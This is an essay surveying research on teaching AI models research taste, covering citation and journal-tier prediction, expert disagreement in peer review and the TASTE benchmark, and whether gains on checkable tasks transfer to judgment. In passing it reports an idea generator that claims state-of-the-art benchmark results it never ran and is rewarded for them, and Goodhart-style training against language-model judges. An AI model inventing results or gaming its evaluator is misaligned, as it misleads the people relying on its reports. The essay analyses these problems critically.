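An abstract usually reports a project's findings, which a researcher doesn't know when choosing the project. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticize Tong and colleagues on this point in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, arguing that a judge comparing papers with different goals can rely on how the results are phrased or how popular the topic is.

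Seeing a paper's results does seem to help models predict its citations. Earlier testers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations, and gave the models only a short statement of each paper's core idea. All three did badly. When Gemini could read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the findings, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real one. The task was also harder than Tong and colleagues' main test of Scientific Judge because the papers covered one narrow area and all had at least 20 citations. In the main test, the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count.

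Kale and colleagues used a language model to extract the goal and central idea from about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the findings, and sorted the papers into five bands by citations per year. A model trained on half of these papers put 48.0% of the papers it hadn't trained on in the right band and 90.6% within one band of it. GPT-5 scored 27.7% and 75.3%. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. So the text of an idea contains information about its later reception, even without the results. But the model wasn't tested separately on papers from after the training period, so some of its success may come from knowing which topics became popular.

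### Learning from journals' decisions

Citations also take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available to reviewers deciding whether an idea deserves attention. For these reasons, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where articles had been published instead of on citations.

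The researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it, then trained models to predict the tier from the pitch. With four equally common tiers, guessing scores 25%. After training on roughly 2,000 to 5,600 articles per field, the best models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Two leading general-purpose models averaged 34.3% and 30.9% across the eight fields. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%, while the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

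The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident, averaging 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort submissions and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

General models did far worse here than GPT-5.4 did at predicting citations, partly because they had to sort articles into four tiers. Six of the 11 general models tested on management never put an article in the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. Even before training, then, it could compare ideas fairly well, but it was much worse at judging where the boundaries between the journal tiers lay.

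A model could also score well by learning which subjects and phrases top journals favor. Gong and colleagues doubt this because untrained models should have been able to use the same cues, but those models had no examples of which pitches went with which tier. When the researchers cut the pitches down to bare statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's score in the four-tier test fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The smallest model in its family had depended heavily on the wording, and its score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

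Journals accept or reject an article before anyone can build on it. These models therefore learned to imitate editors, which is useful but doesn't show that they learned from long-run outcomes. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of objective merit.

### Forecasting which method will work

Other researchers have measured outcomes with benchmark scores, which don't depend on the authors' fame. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading general models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would perform better.

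*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks, with names, dates and results removed from the descriptions. Each pair was shown in both orders. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner both times in 77.1% of cases, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

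The advantage shrank on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The same model scored 45.7% on these, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, and the best of the other trained versions reached 49.1%. Among the easiest pairs, most versions also did better when the newer method won. One version's explanations for its choices cited a method as more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. Newer methods usually top leaderboards, so a model can get many answers right by recognizing modern-sounding techniques, without evaluating why they work.

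Even a perfect forecaster of benchmark scores would only be predicting, because somebody has already chosen the benchmark. The same is true of citations. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect, and their judge learns to predict that outcome. The definition already determines how much a popular software tool is worth compared with a little-cited treatment for a rare disease.

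Teaching models to explain their forecasts has had mixed results. Mule and colleagues' reasoning version scored 71.4%, while the version that only gave answers scored 77.1%. Gong and colleagues found a wider gap in management, where a model trained by reward to reason first scored 40.3% and models trained only to name the tier scored 55.0% to 59.2%. They suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. Reasoning isn't always a handicap, since Scientific Judge reasons before it answers and does well, but it also had more than a hundred times as many examples.

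### Merit, fame and fashion

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) argues that citations and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and connections more than research quality. Sociologists call one part of this the Matthew effect, in which papers and authors that already have recognition attract more of it.

Tong and colleagues' comparison of papers by the same professor deals with only some of this, because one of the two papers may have had a better-known co-author or more publicity. They acknowledge that their checks can't remove every bias in citations. The tests on reviewers' scores and online attention help less than they seem to, because reviewers and journalists may follow the same fashions as the scientists who cite the papers.

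One response is to combine several measures. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines on a seven-part index and compares ten models' assessments with those scores. The models generally did better when they had tools for looking up bibliographic data. This is unsurprising because the index itself comes from bibliographic data, and it is little evidence that the models can recognize a good idea. Trehan and Chopra avoid such measures. They show a model a project's results and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. Each of eight models chose the authors' suggestion in both orders of presentation between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't count the other choices as mistakes, so their test describes a model's taste without measuring how good it is.

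Citations may also become less useful for training judgment as AI systems write more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested language models that could cite at most 10 of 30 papers. The papers had their real titles and abstracts, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. The models still concentrated their citations, and because they largely shared preferences, even the best mixture of 11 models removed less than half of the excess concentration. The experiment didn't test what happens when earlier citations affect which papers the models see next. But if models choose many of the citations in future papers, a judge trained on those citations will partly learn other models' preferences.

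### Ideas that break with the past

A judge can predict citations well and still give bad advice about risky ideas. Suppose that every conventional paper in a field gets 40 citations. Unorthodox papers usually get 5, but one in 50 gets 5,000. An unorthodox paper then gets about 105 citations on average, more than twice as many as a conventional one. But if we compare one paper of each kind, the conventional paper has more citations 98% of the time. A judge rewarded for picking the more cited paper will therefore always pick the conventional one, and a funder who follows its advice will never support unorthodox work, even though that work gets more citations on average.

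A comparison records which option won but not by how much. Tong and colleagues' method has this problem, because they define impact by expected citations but train the judge on which paper won each comparison. The college-admissions chatbot that learned to leave out Pell Grants went wrong for the same reason. Kale and colleagues' five bands preserve more information, but the top band starts at 40 citations a year, so a paper with 40 counts the same as one with 4,000. Developers could train on the full counts instead, but a few enormous successes would then dominate what the model learns.

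Some important papers also go unnoticed for years. Tong and colleagues suggest identifying them by modeling how citations build up over time. That might work for papers whose slow start follows a familiar pattern, but it requires older examples whose late success is already on record.

Standards also change over time. Gong and colleagues trained one management model on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, while a model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older model rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals becoming more selective. It was also trained on a quarter fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference. They recommend retraining regularly and expect the basic signal to last. Retraining would correct the inflated ratings, but it wouldn't necessarily remove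 the bias towards incremental work that they acknowledge is likely, because recent decisions may share that bias.

### Training a model to propose ideas

A judge that can rank ideas can also be used to train a model to produce them. Tong and colleagues built a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

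To test the result, Tong and colleagues asked three general models which of two ideas would get more citations and took the majority vote. The larger Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers were published after the training period. Against the ideas of three leading general models, its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after.

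Most of the improvement over the untrained version did not depend on citations. When the researchers ran the same tournaments with a judge they had not trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time in one test and 70.5% in the other. Learning from citations added 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively. The rest came from training the Thinker to produce answers that a language model rates highly, and the final test also used a language model's ratings.

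That makes the evaluation partly circular. Tong and colleagues point out that their three-model vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But nobody wrote those papers to score well with a language model, whereas the Thinker's training searches for ideas that such a judge rates highly. This is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

Kale and colleagues tried to reduce this circularity in two ways. They trained their judge on one half of their papers and their idea generator on the other, so the generator couldn't benefit from ideas that the judge had memorized. They also used separate models for the final evaluation, which compared each generated idea with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. An idea that passes earns between one and five points, with more points if the real paper is in a higher citation band.

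The trained generator's ideas passed a majority vote of the three evaluators 51.7% of the time, up from 30.7% before training. The pass rate rose with every evaluator, but the rates after training differed widely. GPT-4.1 passed 81.8% of the ideas and GPT-5.1 passed 19.9%.

The separate halves do guard against memorized answers. The comparison with real papers is a weaker safeguard, because the citations belong to the real paper and whether the new idea compares well with it still depends on a language model's judgment. In an example that Kale and colleagues present as a success, the generator produced a proposal for a system that detects faked faces, including a claim that the system achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks. The generator had run no experiments, so an evaluator that accepts such a claim will reward a made-up result.

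### Comparing proposals with what people did next

Researchers can also check generated ideas against later papers instead of having a model rate them. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested 100 ideas from a system that first searched papers from before June 2023, and 100 from the same language model without searching. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper from the following 30 months that was highly cited or appeared at a leading conference.

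A language model rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the first set scored two and a half times as high as the second when compared with real papers. Within the first set, ideas that the model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), as did those it rated as likely to have more impact. This is a reason to distrust evaluations that rely on a language model's ratings, although Jiang used a different model and a different kind of question from Tong and colleagues. The experiment is also flawed because the language model that generated the ideas had training data up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers the ideas were meant to predict.

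Jiang's method gives no credit to a good idea that nobody pursued. All the archives have this gap, much as New York's bail records had no outcomes for jailed defendants. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas, but considers this an acceptable trade-off for measuring whether a system can anticipate real research.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks at what such a method might be missing. The researchers had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same approaches.

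Eleven reviewers then read 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They scored the proposals' chance of success at 54 out of 100 when a 2026 paper had a similar idea and at 47 when none did. Human papers scored about 70 in both groups. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

That result is somewhat encouraging for training on archives, but the comparison favored the human papers. Researchers had already tried the ideas in those papers and chosen to publish them, while the proposals were untested. Reviewers also suspected that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have lowered the proposals' scores. Proposals that resembled human work weren't necessarily good either, since Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings.

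Zhong and colleagues plan to keep scoring new proposals against the papers that follow, which will at least rule out models that already had access to the answers. But if a proposal matches no later paper, someone has to carry it out to find out whether it was any good. Tong and colleagues suggest doing this with some of Scientific Thinker's ideas. It would take a few months to learn whether the experiments worked, and several years to learn whether other scientists found the results worth building on.

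## Do experts agree enough for there to be something to learn?

Instead of waiting years for citations or renewals, we can ask experts now which project is better and train a machine on their answers. This works only if the experts agree enough for the machine to learn something consistent. If they choose at random, how often the machine matches their choices also doesn't measure its judgment.

Some arithmetic shows how far disagreement limits a score. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

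*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If experts agree 53% of the time, even a perfect judge would match a given expert's choices only about 62% of the time. If they agree 77% of the time, a perfect judge would match 87%. A machine that matches 60% of an expert's choices is therefore close to the maximum in the first case and far below it in the second.

Baig and colleagues ran into this problem while building TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of proposals for AI safety research. In a side experiment, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so their choices were almost no evidence of which proposals were better or whether the AI had caught up with people.

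### Why experts disagree

Suppose two team leads look at the same figures, and one picks the feature while the other picks the repairs. They may disagree only because one of them was tired and would choose differently tomorrow. Random inconsistency like this harms training least because it tends to cancel out over many choices, as it did in Goldberg's formulas.

Or one lead may know that a large customer is about to leave because of the outages. The two might agree once both knew this. If a machine were trained only on their choices, the examples would seem to conflict, so its developers should record what each lead knew, or have the leads share what they know before choosing.

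The two leads may instead know the same facts but disagree because one cares more about the engineers' sleep. Collecting more of their choices won't resolve that disagreement. A model can learn each lead's weights separately, but pooling their choices would hide the conflict. If the two projects are on a par, in Chang's sense, even leads with the same values could choose differently without either making a mistake.

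A disagreement rate combines all of these causes. To separate them, researchers have to go further, such as by asking the same person the same question twice or supplying the missing facts.

### Judges and underwriters

In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe how much professionals disagree when they are supposed to be interchangeable. One of their examples is a 1981 study in which, according to Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.5 years.

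Companies can measure how much their experts disagree with a noise audit, in which several employees independently judge the same realistic case. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer, because if the judgments vary, the errors must vary too. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit at an insurance company, where the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%, and between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims it was 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

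Some judges are harsher than others overall, which the book calls level noise. This needn't affect a model that learns from comparisons, since a harsh judge and a lenient one can still rank cases in the same order. Occasion noise, the day-to-day variation in one judge's decisions, is random, so training can average it out. But the largest source of noise is often pattern noise, where judges rank the cases differently. For example, a judge may be lenient in general but severe when the victim was vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein attribute these differences to people's values, preferences and tastes, so they last, and a model could learn them for each judge.

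Averaging judges' sentences reduces the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. With panels of nine randomly chosen judges, the typical gap between two panels' average sentences would be 1.2 years, about a third of the gap between two individual judges. But if half the judges think youth should reduce a sentence and half think it shouldn't, the average gives young offenders a reduction that neither half thinks is right.

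Rules can also produce agreement. The United States introduced binding sentencing guidelines in 1984, and they became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned roughly to its previous level and that judges were happier. A machine could have predicted sentences more easily while the guidelines were binding, but only because judges had less freedom to disagree.

### Two committees for the same papers

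In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested its reviewers' judgment in much the same way, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as the conference's chairs, revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on 39%.

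Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers and that about half of the accepted list would again likely change if the process were rerun. Conferences may be able to measure this disagreement without a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at another conference, ICLR, from its ordinary reviews, and one of its simulations matches the 23% disagreement at NeurIPS.

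Cortes and Lawrence also analyzed about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014. They modeled each score as the sum of a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and an opinion specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed harshness and leniency, the shared part and the specific opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

On those figures, averaging three reviewers per committee should have given a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' scores, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and influence one another, so some of their agreement comes from the discussion. Agreement within a group that has discussed a paper is therefore weaker evidence of a common standard than agreement between groups that haven't discussed it with each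 other.

Even groups that agree can be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would be consistent, but the criterion would be absurd. To measure more than consistency, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

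That may be a little harsh. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact did predict citations slightly, with a correlation of 0.16. But the result suggests that a model trained on reviewers' scores would learn more about avoiding bad research than about choosing among good projects.

### Raising agreement in TASTE

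To get a more reliable signal, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, so that two people persuading each other wouldn't count as a shared standard.

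The researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion and 49% after, so talking didn't help overall. It seemed to help only where researchers said they were strongly confident, raising agreement from 59% to 68%. Averaging the partners' scores from before discussion gave 57%. Each figure is rough because it comes from only about 40 to 70 comparisons.

The discussions also showed why people disagreed. Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

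| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
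| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about what the research was worth. Nearly a third were about facts that one person knew and the other didn't, or that nobody knew yet. Experiments could eventually settle many of these, and better writing would have prevented others. This is encouraging for training, because much of the disagreement isn't a permanent conflict of values. But it also means the researchers' choices partly reflect forecasts that may be wrong.

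To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as the confident researcher 77% of the time. That figure could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the limit removed. They also give a more conventional measure, which uses only researchers who had scored both proposals. It shows 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the pairs.

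Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%. By the arithmetic above, that would mean it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher. Most of the other models did no better than chance, but with so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Part of the gap may have little to do with taste. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, models overrated the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

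### What the filters remove

The filters are sensible for a test, since a question without a reliable answer can't measure much, but they discard most of the decisions that researchers face. After discussion, both researchers had a preference in 285 comparisons of proposals that answered the same question. Only 58 of these comparisons started from a strongly confident judgment, and only 18 (6% of the 285) also had a two-point gap.

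The other 94% include the close calls. A laboratory might have to choose between a safe project with a modest payoff and a risky one that could matter far more. Researchers who find this choice hard will report weak confidence or give the two projects similar scores, and the pair will be left out of the benchmark. A model could match the researchers' 77% on TASTE by learning to recognize obviously weak proposals and still be no help with such a choice.

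The filters also narrowed the range of opinion. Confident researchers who used the whole scale supplied more of the labels, and two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92. Other researchers' scores mostly supported those labels, but a model that performs well has still learned the firm opinions of a few people, which may differ from what the field would prefer.

### Learning one researcher's taste

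Instead of discarding disagreement, developers can try to learn it. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. They trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, then tested it on requests it hadn't seen:

| Whose preferences the model predicted | Trained on the first researcher | Trained on the second researcher |
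|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second researcher | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each model predicted its own researcher best, by about two points in one case and five in the other. This suggests a small but lasting difference in taste, because random inconsistency wouldn't carry over to new requests. But most of what the models learned was common to both researchers. Reward models trained on ratings from three AI systems were much worse at predicting the human researchers, scoring between 46% and 67%.

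The agreement looks far higher than in TASTE, but the task was probably easier. The five ideas for each request came from five AI models of very different ability, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner. Two people are also too few to show how much researchers' tastes vary.

### Better designs, less valuable questions

Choosing a research question and designing a study to answer it are different skills, and experts may agree more about one than the other. Hall and Myers (2026) tested the two skills separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares AI research proposals with highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's advisors.

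Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. PhD candidates and AI graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach people more about something important.

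GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. It and other early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effects from other differences between the states. Almost all new models from January 2026 onward beat Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history assigns people to different conditions almost at random. But these designs were only on paper, and a proposed natural experiment may not work once someone checks the data. Snyder's published studies had already passed that test.

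The newest models still mostly lost on the value of their questions. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political science question important, or that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in such a varied field, which would leave models with nothing to learn. They take the second possibility seriously because their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it.

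The second reading doesn't easily explain why the models lost, because they would have won about half the time if the graders had chosen at random. Graders can share an overall preference without agreeing much on particular pairs. Suppose two graders each pick Snyder's question in a random 70% of pairs. They will agree on 58% of pairs, which is what chance predicts for two people with that preference, so a measure of agreement that corrects for chance will be zero even though Snyder wins easily. Unless the losses came mainly from the AI graders, people seem to share at least a rough sense that Snyder's questions were better.

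The graders also couldn't easily have favored human questions for being human, since they didn't know who had written them. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that Hall and Myers chose papers that had already proved influential, while the models' proposals hadn't been selected that way. A fairer test, which Hall and Myers say they would love to run, would use ideas that Snyder hasn't yet published.

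### Other ways to define a right answer

Researchers can use another standard instead of asking a new panel which idea is best. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the scores that ICLR's reviewers gave papers for soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions. From 35,209 submissions, they kept 1,099 where the reviewers were confident, agreed closely and gave a clearly high or low score. They then removed the results, leaving only the hypothesis and the plan.

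Twelve models, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the newest, approved an average of 74% of the unsound plans and 92% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but just 36% of the sound ones. The stricter instruction didn't make the models better at telling good plans from bad, since with the two groups weighted equally, they were right 59% of the time with the first instruction and 58% with the second.

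The reviewers had seen the full papers, including results that may have exposed flaws nobody could have found in the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results, with one researcher per plan. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Soundness is also narrower than research taste, because a sound study may not be worth doing.

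Trehan and Chopra tested which of two next steps models choose for a project, using the recommendation of the project's own authors as the reference point. They showed every pair in both orders, which let them separate random inconsistency from stable preference. Depending on the model, between 12.5% and 28.7% of choices changed with the order. In another 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, the model rejected the authors' recommendation both times. Several models often rejected the same recommendation, and most of these preferences stayed the same when the request was reworded.

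In a small pilot, ten participants made 95 choices and picked the authors' suggestion 61% of the time. A model that agrees with the authors on 60% of pairs may therefore agree with them about as often as other researchers do, although the participants saw each pair in only one order.

Zhong and colleagues' IdeaTaste benchmark compares AI proposals with a whole community's later publications, so it doesn't depend on any two people agreeing. It breaks each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gives more weight to the parts that papers seldom share. By this measure, a human paper shared only 11% to 14% of its idea with the handful of papers most similar to it. The AI proposals scored well below that, and generating up to 17 times as many didn't close the gap. The benchmark can show that models' choices differ from researchers' choices, but not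 whether the researchers chose well, because publications record what they chose to do.

A field may also benefit from this variety. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about conferences. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better, so that one type of paper isn't rejected every time. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared elsewhere, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

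Suppose each conference has a 30% chance of accepting an unusual but excellent paper. If its authors submit it to three conferences that decide independently, it has a 66% chance of being published. If all three conferences rely on the same model, and the model has learned the majority's dislike of such papers, the second and third submissions will probably have the same result as the first.

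## Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to judgment?

AI developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at mathematics and programming because a computer can check each answer immediately. Feedback on judgment is scarcer and comes from customer renewals, citations and expert panels. If practice at mathematics and programming also makes the model better at choosing what to study or build, the model can learn judgment with much less of that feedback.

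### Todd's argument

In December 2026 Todd argued that AI's weakness on hard-to-check tasks won't last. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is worse at hard-to-check tasks than at mathematics and programming, but being worse at something is different from not improving at it.
2. Whether a task is checkable is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer.
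3. Models also generalize, so what they learn on easily checked tasks helps them with others.
4. So AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them.

Todd thinks this could happen much faster if someone discovers a more efficient way for AI to learn. Searching for one is probably itself a checkable task, so the discovery could come in as little as a year.

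Exponential growth can make a short delay look like a huge gap. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months in both programming and planning, but planning is two years behind. The programming tasks AI can handle will always be 64 times as long as the planning tasks it can handle. Yet in two years it will handle planning tasks as long as the programming tasks it handles today.

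Todd finds it difficult to name any kind of task on which AI isn't improving quickly. On LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, models try to reproduce experts' scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On one legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November. Readers who took a New York Times quiz preferred AI-generated text to text by famous authors more than half the time.

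Todd also reports that AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books in 2026, and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On those figures, they earn less than half as much per book as other books. A person may have chosen the subject and thrown away the bad chapters, so the sales don't show how much of the judgment came from the AI.

Together, these trends are good evidence against the view that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence for step 3, because developers also train models directly on people's preferences and on rubrics. Better creative writing may come from that training rather than from practice at mathematics. Researchers could measure the carry-over by training a model further on checkable tasks alone and testing whether its judgment improves.

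Step 2 is true of only some decisions. The software company could train a model on renewals, though slowly, but no amount of waiting would show how much an engineer's sleep is worth.

Todd does allow that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast.

### Week-long tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third every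 time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

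The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. METR's usual method treats the human time for each task as exact, even when only a few people tried it or nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether they did.

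Most of METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, which fits Todd's first step. It also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

The November update added some tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, and that the models rated arguments less well than people did.

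These results don't contradict Todd's claim that models are catching up with experts. Models are still worse than experts at rating arguments on LMCA, too. A single round of tests can show how far behind the models are, but not whether the gap is closing.

### Research inside OpenAI

METR tests models on purpose-built tasks, but OpenAI has published data on how AI performs in the company's own work. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in the parts of that work that require judgment.

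*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, these forecasts imply task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observes.

With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months, close to Todd's "couple of years". But Naam also found that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents can handle rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If the length of real work that agents can handle doubled only every 7.2 months, they would take three years to reach today's forecast level, and the forecast would be 1,000 times higher by then.

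Four months is a short time, though, and OpenAI's researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. These figures also cover all kinds of research work, much of which involves little judgment.

### Finding a method for someone else's goal

Anthropic describes how its employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. A newcomer might repair a broken export button, while someone more experienced might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter, which is the same question the team lead faces.

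AI has improved fastest where people supply both the goal and a way to measure it. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

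METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar test with people in charge. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight.

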